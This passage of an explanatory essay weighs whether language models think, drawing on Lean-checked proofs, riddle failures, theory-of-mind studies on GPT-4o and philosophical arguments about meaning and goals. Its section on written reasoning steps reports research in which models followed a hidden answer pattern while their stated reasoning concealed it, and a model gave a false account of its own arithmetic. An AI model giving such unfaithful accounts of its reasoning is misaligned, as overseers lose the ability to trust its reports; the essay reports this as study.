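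This is better evidence than good conversation. A plausible style can persuade a human judge, but it doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. Claude also could not have memorised the proof, because none existed before. It is harder to say how much of the thinking was Claude's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report of months of repeated work under expert guidance, so the system that found the proof was a mathematician together with a model. The report contrasts this with several hundred results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those came from a single prompt, so much less of the credit for them belongs to human guidance.

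Language models have also failed at problems that most people find easy. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother was the one who had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Their source dates from 2024, and current models may do better. Millière and Buckner mention that models that could solve advanced mathematical problems failed in similar ways on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

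Sceptics conclude that the models were matching each riddle to one they had memorised. Whether that follows depends on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge and procedures a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A system can perform well without competence, as when a student has seen the exam paper in advance, or perform badly despite having it. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a fault in perception, and argue that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well.

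Cappelen and Dever describe a case that could count for or against attributing thought to ChatGPT. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When they made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still described a complicated series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat. They compare ChatGPT to an inattentive student. A sceptic can answer that, by giving the warning, they did the hardest part for ChatGPT, which was to notice that this puzzle was different.

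People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", though the Ark was Noah's. People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. The argument "All dogs have four legs, poodles have four legs, so poodles are dogs" sounds acceptable until one replaces "poodles" with "cats". In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show content effects too. Grzankowski and colleagues take this as a sign that models use shortcuts somewhat like ours.

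These parallels are good evidence against the view that a silly mistake proves the absence of reasoning. They are weaker evidence that models reason as people do, because a system trained on human writing might pick up human errors from it. Models also have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. Someone who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not need a warning about the size of a boat. But this difference is evidence against reasoning in models only if we assume that every reasoner must find the same things easy.

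### Predicting what somebody will do

Psychologists call the ability to track what others believe and want "theory of mind." In the standard test, a character doesn't know that something has changed, and the test-taker has to predict what the character will think or do. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed the original version of such a task. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the task so that the bag in the story was transparent, and the model still predicted that the character would have a false belief about what was inside. A later study eliminated many of these errors by spelling out what the changes implied, so some of them may have come from a poor grasp of transparent bags rather than of minds.

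Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, designed a test that doesn't depend on trick wording. They ran it in November 2024 on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A character, Jason, stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The model reads what Jason likes and what he believes is in each container, then predicts which he will open. He should usually choose the box, and walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions most closely matched those of a program that accounted for Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking.

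Then the researchers disguised the same problem. Now the character is at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. Every situation in the first version has an exact counterpart in the second, so a model with a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to action should treat the two alike. These are the correlations between GPT-4o's judgements in the two versions, where 1 would be a perfect match:

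| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and likes together | 0.39 |

Its predictions of actions also fitted poorly with its inferences about what lay behind such actions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it did well on social tasks without an abstract or consistent theory of mind. However, the two versions match perfectly only if a long wait is equivalent to a short walk, as the comparison program assumes but real people might not.

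The result may not hold for newer models either. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, required models to act on what they and others knew rather than just describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task. Newer models matched people at tracking what others knew, but even the best failed to track their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning first.

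### Are the written steps the reasoning?

Many models now write out a long series of steps before they answer. If these steps were a transcript of the model's thinking, researchers could find out how it reasons by reading them and would not need probes.

The steps can affect the answer, because what the model writes becomes part of its input. Ackerman found that models succeeded at the task about their own knowledge only when they could write, which is evidence that this happens. In other cases the steps seem to make little difference. Vankov and colleagues' model did about as well on most of their tasks when they made it skip the steps.

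A model's written steps can also leave out what decided its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a few worked examples of multiple-choice questions, with the options arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the choice with arguments about the subject and didn't mention the pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 was similar, but it came after the answer.

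Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular step by changing it. Suppose a model has written "12 boxes of 6 eggs make 72" and still has to subtract 5 broken eggs. A researcher replaces 72 with 82. If the model continues with 77, it was relying on the written number. If it continues with 67, it either had the right total from somewhere else or detected the error, and it would take more tests to tell which.

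So the written steps may be part of a model's reasoning without being a complete or faithful record of it. Similarly, a pupil uses her written working to get the answer, but it doesn't show how she remembered that six sevens are 42. As with carrying the 1, an unfaithful record gives little support to premise 3, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't reason. Some results are also valid however the model reached them. Lean, for example, checks whether each line of a proof follows from what came before, regardless of Claude's reasons for writing it.

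### "It only predicts the next word"

Some people think all this evidence is irrelevant because they already know what a language model does. They say it predicts the next word, or multiplies matrices, so there is no need to suppose that it thinks.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that explaining a model's output as word prediction rules out reasoning only if the two explanations compete. A description of a woman's neurons can explain why she took an umbrella, and it may still be true that she took it because she expected rain. Predicting words can also involve reasoning. To predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to either solve a small logic problem or remember the answer. The explanation is also uninformative, because any output is a predicted word. Knowing that a model predicts words doesn't help anyone predict which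 puzzles it will get wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training plausibly explains away one kind of behaviour. Models learn from countless descriptions of how people feel, which is enough to account for a model writing that it feels sad. One might say the same of a model writing that it believes something. Training also explains why a model sounds like somebody who reasons, but something further has to explain why it answers new problems correctly. Although a model can imitate a sad person's words without being sad, it can't produce a valid proof without getting the proof right.

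### Consciousness, bodies and goals

Searle would not accept correct results as enough to attribute thought to a system. Cappelen and Dever quote his comparison of three remarks. "I am thirsty" describes a real mental state. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really is about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the first kind of aboutness intrinsic and the third derived. Many philosophers hold that any meaning in a language model is derived from its users' language. Emma Borg, for example, thinks that a model's sentences are meaningful, but that it may make no sense to say the model understands them.

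Cappelen and Dever answer with the case of Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned the words from other people, so her thought also derives its content from a language that others made meaningful, but it is still a thought. The example shows that a thinker can borrow the content of some of her thoughts, but not that a system could borrow all of its content, since Alex can also see and handle things. Cappelen and Dever add that even what she sees has content because evolution shaped her senses to represent certain things, so that content also depends on something outside her.

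Other philosophers, including George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, hold that a state can be about something only because of what it is like to be in it, a view known as phenomenal intentionality. If this is right, a system without experiences has no thoughts, whatever it can prove, and we would have to settle whether AI is conscious before we could settle whether it thinks. But much human thinking seems to happen without experience. Someone may give up on a crossword clue at night and wake with the answer. Searle replied to such cases that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious, which protects the view but makes it harder to test.

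Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness. Where it does, he says, it depends on "access" consciousness, which means that information in one part of a system is available to many others. Current models can have that without feeling anything. He compares "think" with "lift", which once described only people and animals and now describes forklifts. But people who believe that thinking consists in an experience will find the comparison unconvincing, because nobody ever believed that about lifting.

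The lack of a body is a weaker objection than it used to be. Researchers have connected language models to robots, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe one such robot that can pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on request. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether even consciousness requires a body, so a critic can't just assume that belief does.

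The philosopher Tom Cochrane thinks a mind needs goals of its own, and that AI agents have none. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), he starts from the idea that mental states are about things, and adds that picking something out, in perception or thought, is a task somebody performs for a purpose. A thermostat regulates the temperature, but the goal of regulating it belongs to the people who use it. AI agents can come up with surprising sub-goals, but Cochrane considers these meaningless apart from the aims people gave the agents, just as running past a defender is meaningless unless the player is trying to score. Living things have goals of their own because their mental activity grows out of the processes that keep them alive.

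Goldstein and Levinstein also count it against coding agents that their objectives come from a user's prompt. Cappelen and Dever reply that children get many of their interests from their parents, and the interests are still the children's own. People didn't choose to feel hunger either, since it evolved. Cochrane makes the stronger point that a hungry person cares whether she eats. But an accountant who doesn't care about a client's tax return still has to think to complete it. Cochrane can reply that she cares about her fee, so she is still working toward a goal of her own. He would then have to show that caring is part of the thinking itself and not just her reason for doing it. Caring is more plausibly part of wanting something than part of working something out.

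### With or without the computational theory

Someone can accept the computational theory of mind and still deny that present AI systems think. Van Rooij and colleagues, for example, accept that cognition is computation but call AI systems decoys. A strict account of inference can also lead to this position. Millière and Buckner describe one by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which an inference is a computation that applies a logical rule to sentence-like representations, regardless of their content. On this account, going from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" by learned association is computation but not inference. A philosopher who holds this view can agree that people think by computing and still doubt that a language model makes inferences until someone finds computations inside it that apply logical rules in this way.

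One can also consistently reject the theory and hold that AI systems think. An interpretationist might agree with van Gelder that brains don't compute, and still credit a coding agent with beliefs because doing so explains what it does. Cappelen and Dever don't mention computation at any step of their argument. They say that their answers don't depend on the details of ChatGPT's inner workings, and they deny that interpretability research has so far revealed any mental states. If researchers discovered that a model answers geography questions by an algorithm unlike anything in a human brain, a defender of premise 3 would have to reconsider, while Cappelen and Dever could still say that the model knows the capital of France.
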